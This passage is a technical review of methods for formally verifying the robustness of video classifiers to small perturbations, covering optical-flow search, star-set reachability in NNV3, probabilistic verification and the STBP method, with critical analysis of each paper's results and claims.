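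Wu and Kwiatkowska try to find how large the perturbation set can become before the label changes, whereas a local robustness proof fixes the set in advance. The maximum safe radius is the distance from an input to the nearest altered input that the network misclassifies. No change smaller than this radius causes a misclassification.

### Changing the motion instead of the pixels

Optical flow records, for each pixel, how far and in which direction that part of the picture seems to move between two frames. If the tip of a shoe is at column 100 in one frame and column 104 in the next, the flow at that pixel is 4 pixels to the right. A clip of five frames has four flows, one for each pair of consecutive frames.

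Wu and Kwiatkowska extract these flows, change some of their values slightly, and use the altered flows to rebuild the frames. Changing the shoe's flow from 4 to 5, for example, puts its tip at column 105 in the rebuilt frame. The classifier receives only the rebuilt clip. The flows serve only to create altered clips and to measure how far each clip is from the original.

The changes are applied to the optical flow because a video contains information both within frames and between them. Changing pixels in individual frames treats each frame as a separate image, whereas changing the flow affects both what a frame shows and how it relates to the previous one.

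### A finite grid

Flow values can change by any amount, so there are infinitely many altered clips. The method makes the search finite by changing each value only in steps of a fixed size τ (tau). The experiments measure distance with the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. For D flow values, the grid width is:

grid width = √(D × τ²)

The grid width is the diagonal of one grid cell, so every possible change is within half that width of a grid point. With 100 flow values and a step of 0.1, the grid width is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, so every change is within 0.5 of a grid point.

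Testing the grid points is enough only if the label cannot change between them, and this is where the Lipschitz constant comes in. Suppose that at one grid point the correct class has a score of 0.9 and its closest rival has 0.1, a lead of 0.8. If neither score can change by more than 0.7 per unit of distance, the lead can shrink by at most 1.4 per unit, or 0.7 over a distance of 0.5. A lead of at least 0.1 remains, so everything within 0.5 of this grid point has the same label. In general, a grid point passes this test if:

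lead ≥ (sum of the two scores' Lipschitz constants) × half the grid width

Suppose the nearest grid point with a wrong label is at a distance of 3. That grid point is a misclassified clip, so the true radius is at most 3. It is also at least 2.5, provided that each correctly classified grid point has the same label as every clip within 0.5 of it. A misclassified clip at 2.4, for instance, would be within 0.5 of some grid point. That grid point would then also have a wrong label, at a distance of at most 2.9, but the nearest such grid point is at 3. The error is therefore at most half the grid width.

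### A game with two cooperating players

Finding the nearest misclassified grid point still requires searching a huge number of combinations. Wu and Kwiatkowska formulate the search as a two-player, turn-based game. Player I picks one of the flows, and Player II raises or lowers one value in it by a single step. The game ends when the label changes or the clip leaves the region under study.

The players cooperate to reach a misclassified clip with the smallest total change, so in practice the game is a single search. The game form comes from Wu's work on images, where the players can also compete, with one picking the part of an image that is hardest to attack and the other attacking it. For video, the result of the best possible play equals the distance to the nearest misclassified grid point.

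Computing that distance exactly would take too long for a large network, so the method narrows it down with a lower and an upper bound. A gradient search provides the upper bound. It estimates how strongly each pixel's flow affects the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, and changes the flow accordingly. The upper bound is the distance to the closest misclassified clip found so far.

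The lower bound comes from A*, a standard search algorithm that always continues from the most promising candidate. It ranks candidates by the distance so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining, which must never be too high. Wu uses the same estimate for every candidate, so the search in effect tries changes in order of size. With a step of 0.1, it starts with changes to one value, at distance 0.1. If none changes the label, it tries pairs of values at 0.14, then groups of three at 0.17. The distance it has reached is the lower bound.

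This soon becomes slow. With 100 flow values, there are 200 ways to move one value by one step, 19,800 ways to move two values by one step each, and about 1.3 million ways to move three.

### Results on sports clips

The experiments used UCF101, a collection of 13,320 short videos of 101 types of human action. Wu sampled one frame per second, or about seven frames for a clip of average length. The classifier combined VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that processed VGG16's output. It was 99.72% accurate on test videos.

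It was still possible to mislead it with changes to the flow that were hard to see. One long jump, which the network had labelled correctly with 100.00% confidence, became "floor gymnastics" with 86.10% confidence. For two other clips, Wu reports bounds from both sides:

| Clip | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 52.95 after 1,000 iterations | 5,670.31 after 20 iterations | 107 |
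| Floor gymnastics | 146.61 after 1,500 iterations | 2,100.45 after 20 iterations | 14 |

At the upper bounds, the network labelled both clips "front crawl", with 99.86% and 97.04% confidence. The bounds move closer together as the search continues, but the remaining gaps are wide enough to leave the true radius very uncertain. The two clips' ranges also overlap, so the results don't show which clip is more robust.

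More computing time would narrow the gaps only slowly. The gradient search changes one pixel at a time, which took around 30 minutes per frame on the graphics processors Wu used. Each iteration of either search then took minutes. Even at one minute each, 1,000 iterations of A* take almost 17 hours. As the search tree grew, the lower bound could take hours to rise at all.

Sampling one frame a second also limits how well the results apply to a live camera. At 30 frames a second, the classifier would skip 29 of every 30 frames, including any errors or disturbances in them. A hammer thrower can complete a full turn in under a second, so the flow between two sampled frames may not match the real movement.

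### A closer look at the brightness bound

Wu also brightened whole frames of the hammer throw clip, this time measuring the distance between the pixels of the two videos instead of their flows. The lower bound was 387.97 for the first five iterations and 548.68 after ten. Wu takes this to mean that any smaller increase in brightness is safe.

Those numbers are large because each frame has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. Adding 1 to every value in one frame moves the clip by √150,528, or about 388, and doing the same to two frames moves it by about 549. The reported bounds match these distances almost exactly, so the step was evidently a single level, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

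If brightness changes only in whole levels, just five brightened clips are closer than 548.68, each with a different one of the five frames made one level brighter. Brightening the entire clip by one level, which nobody would notice, gives a distance of about 868, which is outside the bound.

### Gaps in the guarantee

The upper bounds are reliable because anyone can check each one by running its altered clip through the network. The lower bounds depend on several conditions that are much harder to meet.

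The method's guarantee depends partly on a valid Lipschitz constant. The constant need not be tight, but if it is too low, the method can miss a misclassified clip between grid points. Wu calls this the method's key potential limitation. Because good constants are hard to compute, the thesis assumes that one exists and uses a chosen step size.

A valid constant might require a tiny step. The four flows of a five-frame clip cover about 200,000 pixels at 224 × 224. The network's scores are between 0 and 1, so a lead can't exceed 1. Even if each score changed by at most 1 per unit of distance, the grid width could be at most 1 and the step at most about 0.002.

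Later work on related methods has not entirely removed this problem. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio estimate a Hölder constant, a generalisation of the Lipschitz constant, as they search. They acknowledge that the search could in theory stop at a local minimum and give an incorrect result. According to Varghese and colleagues, the method scales to large networks, including 3D CNNs for video, but the changes it covers are geometric.

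Even with a perfect constant, the error bound has another problem. In the example with 100 flow values, the misclassified grid point is at a distance of 3 from the original. The neighbouring grid point one step closer to the original has the correct label, but to pass the test it would need to keep that label for a distance of 0.5 in every direction. The misclassified point is only 0.1 away, so the neighbour fails. The test therefore cannot establish that the true radius is between 2.5 and 3. If every grid point closer than 2.5 passes, the test establishes only that every change smaller than 2 is safe, which puts the true radius between 2 and 3.

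The limit of 1,000 iterations also seems too low to cover a whole clip. If one flow value per pixel can change, as in Wu's definition, about 400,000 grid points are one step from the original. A* expands one grid point per iteration, so it would stop before expanding them all, and the lower bound would equal one step. With a step of 52.95, half the grid width would be nearly 12,000, about twice the distance at which the gradient search had already found an error.

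The search could get further by changing only selected flow values, but the bound would then cover only those values. In Wu's scalability test, the bound rose faster when fewer flow values could change, which suggests that this is what happened. Wu describes changes within the lower bound as "absolutely safe", which is too strong for a change that can involve every pixel.

### Flow distance and pixel distance

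The grid consists of changes to the flow, but the Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change when the pixels change. A complete proof therefore needs a rule relating flow changes to pixel changes. Wu notes that this relation depends on how the software computes the flow, but does not pursue it further.

The conversion matters because the same change in flow can have very different effects on the image. Moving a patch of plain wall by one pixel changes nothing, but the same shift at the edge between a black shirt and a white wall can change the brightness there by 255 levels. A safe step would therefore have to allow for the sharpest edges in the clip.

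Some changes to the pixels also leave the flow almost untouched. When Wu brightened a frame, the flow hardly changed, because nothing in the scene had moved. Wu sees it as an advantage that flow ignores such changes, but it is a weakness for a guarantee, because the classifier works from the pixels. For example, a sticker that moves with a road sign may barely alter the flow and still change the label. The clip with the sticker would be close to the original in flow distance, but the search would never test it, because shifting the existing picture cannot add a sticker. The search also never alters the first frame, because it uses each flow to rebuild only the later frame of its pair.

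Tumlin and colleagues, who developed NNV3, wrote in 2026 that this was the only earlier work to formally verify video classifiers, and that its perturbations were "restricted to optical flow rather than video content". This fairly describes the main method, but the brightness test changed the frames directly. Wu expects that the method could also handle an object blocking part of the camera's view, but says that flips and rotations would require an extension.

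## Video classifiers and star sets: enclosing every output

Wu and Kwiatkowska searched for the nearest clip that a classifier gets wrong. A verifier can instead fix the set of perturbations, compute a region that contains every output the classifier could produce, and check that the correct class has the highest score throughout that region. *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (Sasaki, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) introduced VideoStar, which does this for 3D convolutional networks. It covers changes to the pixels, not to the optical flow.

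VideoStar is now part of the NNV3 tool, where it is called VolumeStar. VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar*, a page of the tool's documentation, explains that the same four-dimensional array can hold a video or a medical scan, in which depth takes the place of time.

### What a star set contains

A star set describes infinitely many clips with three ingredients: an anchor clip c, which is normally the original video, a list of generator clips v₁ to vₘ, and a list of linear constraints. Each generator is an array of the same size as the anchor and represents one way in which the clip may vary. Every clip in the set has the form

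c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ

where the numbers α₁ to αₘ satisfy the constraints.

A clip of three frames with one pixel each might have brightness values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If only the middle frame may change, by at most 0.1, the star set needs only one generator, (0, 1, 0), whose coefficient α satisfies −0.1 ≤ α ≤ 0.1. The set then consists of all clips of the form (0.2, 0.5 + α, 0.6).

If all three pixels may change independently, the set needs three generators, one for each pixel. If the whole clip may only brighten or darken uniformly, it needs just one, (1, 1, 1). The number of generators depends on how many things can vary separately, and it greatly affects how much computation is needed.

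### Why a convolution loses nothing

A convolution takes a sum of its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and adds a constant called the bias. Tran and colleagues proved for images that such a layer turns one star set into another without approximation. The verifier applies the layer to the anchor, including the bias, and to each generator without the bias, and leaves the constraints unchanged. VolumeStar extends this to filters that also span several frames.

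In the three-frame example, let a filter subtract each frame from the next and then subtract 0.2. The anchor becomes (0.1, −0.1) and the generator becomes (1, −1), so the output set is

(0.1 + α, −0.1 − α), with −0.1 ≤ α ≤ 0.1.

The two outputs always add to zero, because brightening the middle frame raises the first difference and lowers the second by the same amount. Interval bounds would give [0, 0.2] and [−0.2, 0], so a later layer that added the two outputs would get a range of [−0.2, 0.2], while the star set would give exactly zero.

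Average pooling and fully connected layers also consist only of multiplication and addition, so they map star sets exactly as well.

### Why a ReLU forces a choice

If a neuron's value is positive for every clip in the set, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if the value is always negative, the ReLU outputs zero. The difficult case is a neuron whose value can have either sign.

If a neuron's value x ranges from −1 to 2 before the ReLU, an exact verifier splits the star set into one set with the added constraint x ≥ 0, where the output y equals x, and another with x < 0, where y = 0. The split adds no approximation error, but each of these sets may split again at the next neuron. Twenty such neurons can produce 2²⁰ sets, or about a million, and a video network can have many thousands of such neurons.

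The alternative is a relaxation, which keeps a single set but makes it slightly too large. According to VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, NNV treats y as a new variable with three constraints. For a range from l to u, the last of them is y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 2, the constraints are:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ ⅔(x + 1)

On a graph of y against x, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The true ReLU follows the two lower sides. The relaxation is exact at x = −1 and x = 2. At x = 1, it allows any y from 1 to 1.33, although the true value is 1. It is loosest at x = 0, where it allows any y from 0 to 0.67, although the true value is 0.

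This is still much better than an interval, which would allow any y from 0 to 2 whatever x was. In the earlier example, two identical neurons had values in [−0.2, 0.4], and a later layer subtracted one output from the other. Interval arithmetic put the difference in [−0.4, 0.4], while splitting gives exactly zero. The relaxation gives each neuron its own new variable, so it does not force their outputs to be equal, but it limits the difference to about [−0.13, 0.13].

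The relaxation gets looser as the perturbation set grows. Doubling the neuron's range to [−2, 4] doubles the largest error, from 0.67 to 1.33. A larger perturbation set also makes more neurons' ranges cross zero, and each of these neurons adds a variable and three constraints.

### Reading the verdict

After the last layer, the verifier has a star set of class scores. For each rival class, it solves a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear expressions) to check whether the rival can score at least as high as the correct class.

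Suppose the correct class scores 3 + α and its only rival scores 2.5 + 2α, with α between −0.4 and 0.4. The correct class leads by 0.5 − α, which is at least 0.1, so the label is always correct. The separate ranges of the two scores would not prove this, because the correct class can score as low as 2.6 and the rival as high as 3.3.

Local robustness holds if no other class can score as high as the correct one. If another class can, the overlap contains a real counterexample under exact splitting, but under the relaxation it may consist only of outputs that the network cannot produce, so the verdict is "unknown". Tran and colleagues observed this difference on VGG19, a large image classifier. The exact method found an altered photograph of a bell pepper that the network labelled a strawberry, but the relaxation returned "unknown" for the same set.

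### The cost of more frames

A 16-frame colour clip of 32 × 32 pixels has 16 × 3 × 32 × 32 = 49,152 input values. If all of them can change independently, the star set needs 49,152 generators, each the size of the clip. Storing them in full takes about 2.4 billion numbers, or 9.7 gigabytes at four bytes each. Each generator initially changes only one value, so nearly all of these numbers are zero and a program could store them more compactly. But a filter three pixels high, three pixels wide and three frames long spreads one changed value over up to 27 positions, and later layers spread it further.

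At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, the clip has about 2.4 million input values, 49 times as many. The generators take up 49² (about 2,400) times as much memory, roughly 23 terabytes. The computer that Tumlin and colleagues used for NNV3 had 64 gigabytes.

Solving linear programs takes up most of the time. To find out whether a neuron's value can cross zero, the verifier needs lower and upper bounds on that value, and the tightest bounds require one linear program each. Varghese and colleagues therefore count two programs per neuron in every layer. For a single-image layer with 224 × 224 × 32 values, Tran and colleagues estimated about ten hours at 0.01 seconds per program. At the same speed, a layer of that width that kept all 16 frames would take nearly a week. Each program would probably take longer, though, because a video's programs contain more variables.

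NNV first estimates each range from the limits on the individual variables, ignoring the constraints that link them. This quickly rules out many neurons whose ranges cannot cross zero. A setting called the relaxation factor determines how many of the remaining linear programs the tool skips.

Skipping them can make the results much less precise. Tumlin and colleagues report results for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. On one group of 20 problems, the ordinary relaxation proved ten in an average of 0.69 seconds. With the factor at 50%, NNV3 took 0.30 seconds but proved only one. On another benchmark of 50 problems, both settings proved 32, so the loss varies widely between networks.

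Input size matters less when the input can vary in only a few ways. Tran and colleagues verified VGG16 on a full-size photograph in about a minute. Their perturbation set had a single generator, the difference between the photograph and an attacked copy, and its strength could vary by at most 0.0000002. This showed that star sets could pass through a network of that size, but the perturbation set covered far fewer changes than the standard one.

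### Results on digits and traffic signs

Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits, with a limit of 30 minutes per clip. The figures for 16-frame clips of traffic signs come from the original VideoStar study, as quoted by Varghese and colleagues, who compare VideoStar with their own faster method. In both tests, every pixel value in every frame could change independently.

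| Largest change per value | Digits: proved | Digits: average time | Traffic signs: proved | Traffic signs: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 7 of 10 | 36 s | 91.2% of 215 | 222 s |
| 2/255 | 7 of 10 | 38 s | 74.9% of 215 | 460 s |
| 3/255 | 7 of 10 | 36 s | 57.2% of 215 | 1,044 s |

The other three digit clips were "unknown" at every size, which Tumlin and colleagues attribute to the relaxation. They present the test as a demonstration that the method works, and ten clips are too few to show much more. With seven successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Because the results held steady across the sizes tested, it is also unclear how much larger the changes could get before the proofs began to fail.

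The traffic-sign test is more informative because it has more clips and its results change with the perturbation size. Tripling the perturbation size cut proofs from 196 to 123 and made each attempt almost five times slower. The number of input generators stayed the same, so the extra time probably came from neurons that began to cross zero. The figures do not distinguish clips the network can misclassify from robust clips the relaxation failed to prove.

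According to Varghese and colleagues, each of these clips is one photograph of a sign repeated 16 times, with small shifts that imitate a moving camera. The test therefore measures how well the method handles 16 frames, but provides little evidence about classifiers that have to recognise movement.

Tumlin and colleagues list C3D and I3D, two well-known designs for recognising actions, among the networks that VolumeStar supports. NNV3 does not yet support attention, the central mechanism in transformers, so it cannot verify video classifiers that use attention.

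### One label for one short clip

The VolumeStar certificates in these tests cover changes of at most 3/255 per colour value. Glare, a dirty lens or a sticker on the sign can easily change pixels by more than that.

Each certificate also covers only one label for one clip. If a classifier labels the latest 16 frames each time a new frame arrives, a minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,785 full clips. Consecutive clips share 15 frames, but each clip needs its own proof. At the average times for traffic signs, one computer would need about four and a half days to attempt all the proofs at 1/255, and about three weeks at 3/255.

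The classifier keeps no memory between clips, so if all 1,785 proofs succeeded, they would combine without loss, as certificates for single frames do.

### NNV3's probabilistic mode

For networks that are too large for star sets, NNV3 offers a weaker guarantee based on sampling. Tumlin and colleagues tried it on TinyYOLO, a detector that processes single images. They randomly chose three of the 72 problems in a benchmark from the 2023 verification competition, each with changes of up to 1/255. NNV3 reported that the requirement held in all three, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each.

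VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* explains the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the perturbation set, for example one that picks every pixel's change at random within the limit.
2. Draw altered images from it and train a small network, the surrogate, to imitate the detector on them. Then compute a star set that encloses the surrogate's outputs.
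3. Draw a fresh batch of altered images, the calibration samples. Run both networks on each one and record the largest difference between their outputs, after scaling.
4. Sort these errors, pick one at or near the top of the list, and enlarge the star set by that amount.
5. Check the requirement against the enlarged set.

Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 calibration samples per problem and report 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. Coverage is the probability that a new altered image, drawn from the same distribution, has its output inside the enlarged set. Confidence is the probability that the calibration samples produce a set with at least that coverage, since an unusually mild batch would make the set too small.

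The number 9,230 follows from these two targets if the tool uses the second-largest error. That error is too small only if at most one of the samples falls among the worst 0.1% of possible errors. The probability of this is

0.999⁹²³⁰ + 9,230 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹²²⁹ ≈ 0.001

so the confidence is 99.9%.

Both percentages refer to altered versions of one image, so they do not mean that the detector is right on 99.9% of images. Nor do they mean that an attack has only a 0.1% chance of success, because an attacker will not choose pixel changes at random. Suppose an attack needs 100 particular pixels to be within the top tenth of their allowed range. If each pixel's change is independent and equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the probability of drawing such an image is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the samples would almost certainly not include one.

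The enlarged set is not a sound enclosure because, although the star set contains every output of the surrogate, the allowance for the surrogate's errors is estimated from samples. Tumlin and colleagues state that the enlarged set may omit some of the detector's outputs. An omitted output may still meet the requirement, so 0.1% is an upper limit on the share of violations among random draws, at the stated confidence. The limit does not apply to inputs chosen by a deliberate search.

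Size can still be a problem with sampling. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applied the surrogate method to networks that label every pixel of an image. When more of the image was allowed to change, the star-set analysis of the surrogate ran out of time or memory. The paper replaced the trained surrogate with a convex region around sampled outputs, which needs no training and allows for changes to the whole image.

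On a stream, the calibration has to start again for every frame. A minute of video would take 1,800 × 9,230, or about 16.6 million, runs of the detector, and the 0.1% left uncovered in each frame would add up over the minute. To avoid that accumulation, one could draw 9,230 altered versions of the whole minute and record the worst error in each. This takes the same number of runs but gives a single 99.9% figure for all 1,800 frames. The distribution would have to specify how changes in different frames are related, and a guarantee for noise that varies randomly from frame to frame would not cover a smudge that stays on the lens.

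## Perturbations shared between frames: tighter bounds from realistic limits

Some disturbances, such as a smudge on the lens, affect every frame of a clip in much the same way. Varghese and colleagues use this similarity to tighten bounds in Spatio-Temporal Bound Propagation (STBP), their June 2026 method for 3D convolutional networks. Other researchers start from camera movement, which also changes many pixels together.

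### Bounded, shared and fixed changes

In STBP, three kinds of constraint define the perturbation set:

- **Bounded:** a pixel value can change by at most a given amount ε.
- **Shared:** linked pixel values, usually those of the same pixel in successive frames, must all change by the same amount.
- **Fixed:** a pixel value cannot change.

For a clip of 30 colour frames at 32 × 32 pixels, applying the same perturbation to every frame cuts the number of independent values from 92,160 to 3,072. Also restricting the perturbation to a 4 × 4 patch cuts it to 48.

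Every shared change also belongs to the ordinary perturbation set with the same ε, so a certificate for shared changes is easier to obtain than an ordinary one but guarantees less. Varghese and colleagues mistakenly call the shared changes "a strictly richer adversarial set" when they explain why they can certify only small changes.

### An exact bound for the first layer

Before its activation function, a neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values. If the value with weight wᵢ changes by δᵢ, the sum changes by

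w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + w₃δ₃ + …

If the changes are independent, the sum can move by up to ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …), the radius from interval bound propagation. If they are shared, a single δ multiplies the total of the weights, so the sum can move by at most ε × |w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …|.

Take a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 0.5 on the same pixel in three successive frames, and let ε be 0.1:

independent changes: 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.25

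shared change: 0.1 × |1 − 1 + 0.5| = 0.05

To reach 0.25, the pixel would have to get brighter in the first and third frames and darker in the second.

For a real neuron, which covers many pixels, STBP adds up the weights within each group of linked values, multiplies the absolute value of each total by that group's ε, and sums the results to get the bound. Fixed values contribute nothing. The bound is exact because all the groups can reach their worst cases at once.

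A shared change cancels out if the weights in a group add up to zero, as in a filter that subtracts each frame from the next. If all the weights have the same sign, sharing does not tighten the bound. For example, with weights 1, 1 and 0.5, the shared and interval bounds are both 0.25. Varghese and colleagues prove that their bound is strictly tighter than the interval bound only where linked weights have opposite signs.

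The bound is exact for each individual neuron, but because STBP stores a separate range for each one, it loses the relations between neurons that a star set would keep.

Varghese and colleagues also write that interval bounds grow as Dᵈ for a clip with D frames and d input values, which cannot be right. For the 30-frame clip above, Dᵈ has more than 136,000 digits. In the first layer, the bound depends on how many frames the filter spans, and frames beyond that span do not affect it. Later layers can multiply the error, so the bounds may grow exponentially with the number of layers.

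### From the first layer to the label

The exact calculation stops at the first activation function. For the remaining layers, STBP can use ordinary interval bounds or a Lipschitz constant, and both options are sound.

The Lipschitz option treats the first layer's outputs as a single point in a space with one dimension per output. If there are d outputs and each can move by at most r, the point can move by at most √d × r. For each later layer, STBP computes the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a distance, then multiplies these factors to get L. No class score can then change by more than

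L × √d × r

With 10,000 outputs, r = 0.001 and L = 5, the limit is 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5. The correct class's score could fall by 0.5 while a rival's rose by 0.5, so a lead of more than 1 proves that the label won't change.

Varghese and colleagues measured how much the exact first layer contributes by comparing two versions that both used intervals in the later layers. The network classified clips of ten 28 × 28 frames of handwritten digits. The exact calculation made the first layer's ranges about 1.20 times narrower on average, and later layers' ranges remained 1.16 to 1.23 times narrower. Repeating the exact calculation after the first layer brought no further benefit, because the intervals no longer contained information about which changes were shared.

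A factor of 1.2 is much smaller than the factor of five in the worked example. It is also smaller than the factor of about 1.7 by which sharing would narrow the ranges if a filter spanned three frames and its weights were independent random numbers centred on zero. The trained weights on a given pixel therefore probably tend to have the same sign from frame to frame.

The factor of 1.2 also suggests that most of STBP's gains on this network don't come from sharing perturbations between frames. Narrowing the ranges by that factor has roughly the same effect as reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0083. Plain intervals certified none of the digit clips at ε = 0.01 and 53.2% at 0.001, whereas STBP with the Lipschitz option certified 83.2% at 0.01. Most of that difference probably comes from using a Lipschitz constant instead of intervals. Running the Lipschitz option with independent changes to each frame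 would show how much sharing adds.

### Results on actions, steering and medical scans

Varghese and colleagues tested STBP on three more realistic tasks:

- **Actions.** Their first network for UCF-101, the collection of action videos, handled all 101 classes at 256 × 342 pixels and was right 50.8% of the time. For verification, they cut the task to five classes and 30 frames of 32 × 32 pixels, which raised accuracy to 74.4%. They tested 500 clips.
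- **Steering.** The Udacity data come from a camera on a car. The network chose one of three steering classes from 30 frames of 32 × 32 pixels. It was right on 84.2% of 1,123 clips.
- **Medical volumes.** The network classified scans of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, as excitatory or inhibitory. Slices through the tissue take the place of frames. Accuracy was 72.9% on 177 volumes of 32 × 32 × 32 and 73.0% on 352 volumes of 64 × 64 × 64.

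The baseline was CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the class scores. The table gives certified accuracy. STBP used the Lipschitz option.

| Task | ε | CROWN-IBP, whole frame | STBP, whole frame | STBP, patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.01 | 0% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Actions | 0.001 | 2.1% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| Actions | 0.0001 | 49.9% | 48.6% | 61.9% |
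| Steering | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 84.2% |
| Steering | 0.001 | 5.6% | 74.3% | 84.2% |
| Steering | 0.0001 | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| Synapses, 32³ | 0.01 | 0% | 1.1% | 72.9% |
| Synapses, 32³ | 0.001 | 71.8% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Synapses, 64³ | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Synapses, 64³ | 0.001 | 8.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The paper's main results table compares CROWN-IBP with the patch version of STBP. Its caption implies that both sets of figures are for patches, but the column headings in the appendix indicate that only the STBP figures are for patches. This matters most for steering at ε = 0.01, where neither method certifies anything on whole frames but STBP reaches 84.2% when changes are limited to a patch.

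Even the two whole-frame columns offer different guarantees. Linear and interval bounds that ignore sharing also cover independent changes in every frame, so each CROWN-IBP certificate proves more than an STBP certificate. Despite its weaker guarantee, STBP does slightly worse on actions at 0.0001, and it certifies none of the larger synapse volumes at 0.001, where CROWN-IBP certifies 8.2%. The factor √d probably contributes to the second result, because a volume with eight times as many values has about eight times as many first-layer outputs, which multiplies √d by 2.8. Since both methods are sound, a verifier could run both and accept a proof from either.

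The changes are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, ε = 0.01 corresponds to about two and a half steps on a 256-level brightness scale, and ε = 0.0001 to a fortieth of one step. A camera that records 256 levels cannot register a change that small. These rows are useful for comparing verifiers, but of little use for assessing disturbances on a road. At ε = 0.01, the largest change in the table, whole-frame certification is close to zero on every task except actions, where it is 7.3%.

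In the steering and synapse results, the verifier often certifies every input that the network classifies correctly, which is unusual. A network that gives nearly every input the most common label would be easy to certify, and on unbalanced data it could also look accurate. Per-class accuracy would help rule this out. According to the paper's text, patch certification exceeds 85% on driving and medical data, but certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which is at most 84.2% on these tasks.

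STBP's speed is a clearer advantage. It took 0.49 seconds to check an action clip with whole-frame changes and 0.33 seconds with a patch, compared with 0.27 seconds for CROWN-IBP. STBP would need about 14 minutes to check all 1,771 overlapping clips in a minute of video at 30 frames a second.

### The comparison with VideoStar

Varghese and colleagues also compared STBP with VideoStar on traffic-sign clips. With changes of up to 3/255, STBP verified 91.2% of the clips in an average of 0.17 seconds, compared with 57.2% and 1,044 seconds for VideoStar, as reported in *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks*.

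However, the version of STBP in this comparison estimates bounds on the network's scores without proving them. It encloses the first layer's possible outputs in an ellipsoid, draws random points from the surface (75 per clip in the tests on digits), runs the rest of the network on each point and records the highest and lowest scores. Varghese and colleagues call the result an estimate and acknowledge that the procedure is "not strictly sound" with a finite number of samples.

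Even unlimited samples from the ellipsoid's surface would not guarantee a correct bound. Varghese and colleagues argue that each score always reaches its maximum and minimum on the surface, but this is false for some simple ReLU networks. In one dimension, the ellipsoid is an interval, for example from −1 to 1, and its surface is the two endpoints. Two ReLUs can compute −|x|, which is −1 at both endpoints and 0 in the middle. Sampling the surface would therefore give a maximum of −1, although the true maximum is 0.

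The perturbation sets also seem to differ. Varghese and colleagues attribute the advantage over VideoStar to changes shared across frames, whereas in VideoStar every pixel in every frame could change independently. A star set can represent shared changes too. Under Tumlin and colleagues' general definition, a single generator could change the same pixel in all 16 frames, which would reduce the number of input generators by a factor of 16. A fairer comparison would run VideoStar on that smaller perturbation set.

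The networks also differed. The STBP network classified 71.2% of unaltered clips correctly, compared with a reported 87.5% for VideoStar's. The STBP paper gives a rate of 99.98% for changes of up to 1/255, but a single failure among 215 clips would lower the rate to 99.5%, so the figure must be wrong or use a different denominator.

The tests ran on different computers, but Varghese and colleagues reasonably argue that hardware alone cannot explain a more than thousandfold difference in speed. STBP avoids VideoStar's linear programs and needs little more than one pass through the network. Varghese and colleagues also say that the sound versions of STBP run about as fast as the sampling version, or faster. But they do not report how many traffic-sign clips those versions certify, so it is unclear whether STBP can prove more than VideoStar.

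### When a disturbance moves

Varghese and colleagues give a sticker on a car's bumper as an example of a change that frames share. In the basic form of STBP, each pixel position changes by the same amount in every frame, but a sticker on a moving car does not stay on the same pixels. Suppose it brightens a pixel by 0.1 in the first frame and has moved off that pixel by the second. The neuron with weights 1, −1 and 0.5 then changes by 0.1, twice the bound of 0.05 for a shared change, so a certificate that relies on that bound does not cover the sticker.

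Changing light causes a similar problem. If the sticker stays in place but brightens the pixel by 0.1, 0.08 and 0.1 in the three frames, the neuron moves by

0.1 − 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.07

Even a smudge on the lens fits the assumption only approximately, because its effect varies as the scene moves behind it. A smudge that blocks 10% of the light lowers a brightness of 0.8 by 0.08 and a brightness of 0.3 by 0.03. A faulty sensor pixel that always reads slightly too high is a better match.

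The derivation could allow for some variation. Suppose that each frame's change is the sum of a shared part of up to 0.09 and a part of its own of up to 0.01. The neuron can then move by at most

0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.07

This covers the example with changing light and is still far below 0.25. The shared constraints could also link different pixel positions to follow a moving object, but that requires knowing its path accurately. The object also covers more pixels as it gets closer, so linking pixels one-to-one between frames no longer works.

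ST-Bench, a set of test problems that Varghese and colleagues released with STBP, partly addresses movement. They ran the YOLOv12 detector on the videos and recorded the box around each tracked object in every frame. The perturbations stay inside these boxes, so the permitted region moves with the object.

Nobody has verified the detector. If it puts a box in the wrong place, the proof still holds, because the classifier does not use the box, but the proof covers the wrong pixels. If it misses a car, the verification problem may leave out every sticker on that car. At low resolution, a box that is off by one pixel can leave out half of a bumper sticker. A sticker 40 pixels wide in a 640 × 480 image is two pixels wide after the image is shrunk to 32 × 32.

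Real stickers can change a pixel from nearly white to nearly black. At ε = 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels, the patch version of STBP certified 2.6% of action clips, 7.2% of steering clips and none of the synapse volumes. Its patches set fairly realistic limits on where changes can occur, but it can only certify robustness to changes much weaker than those a sticker could cause.

### Verifying against camera movement

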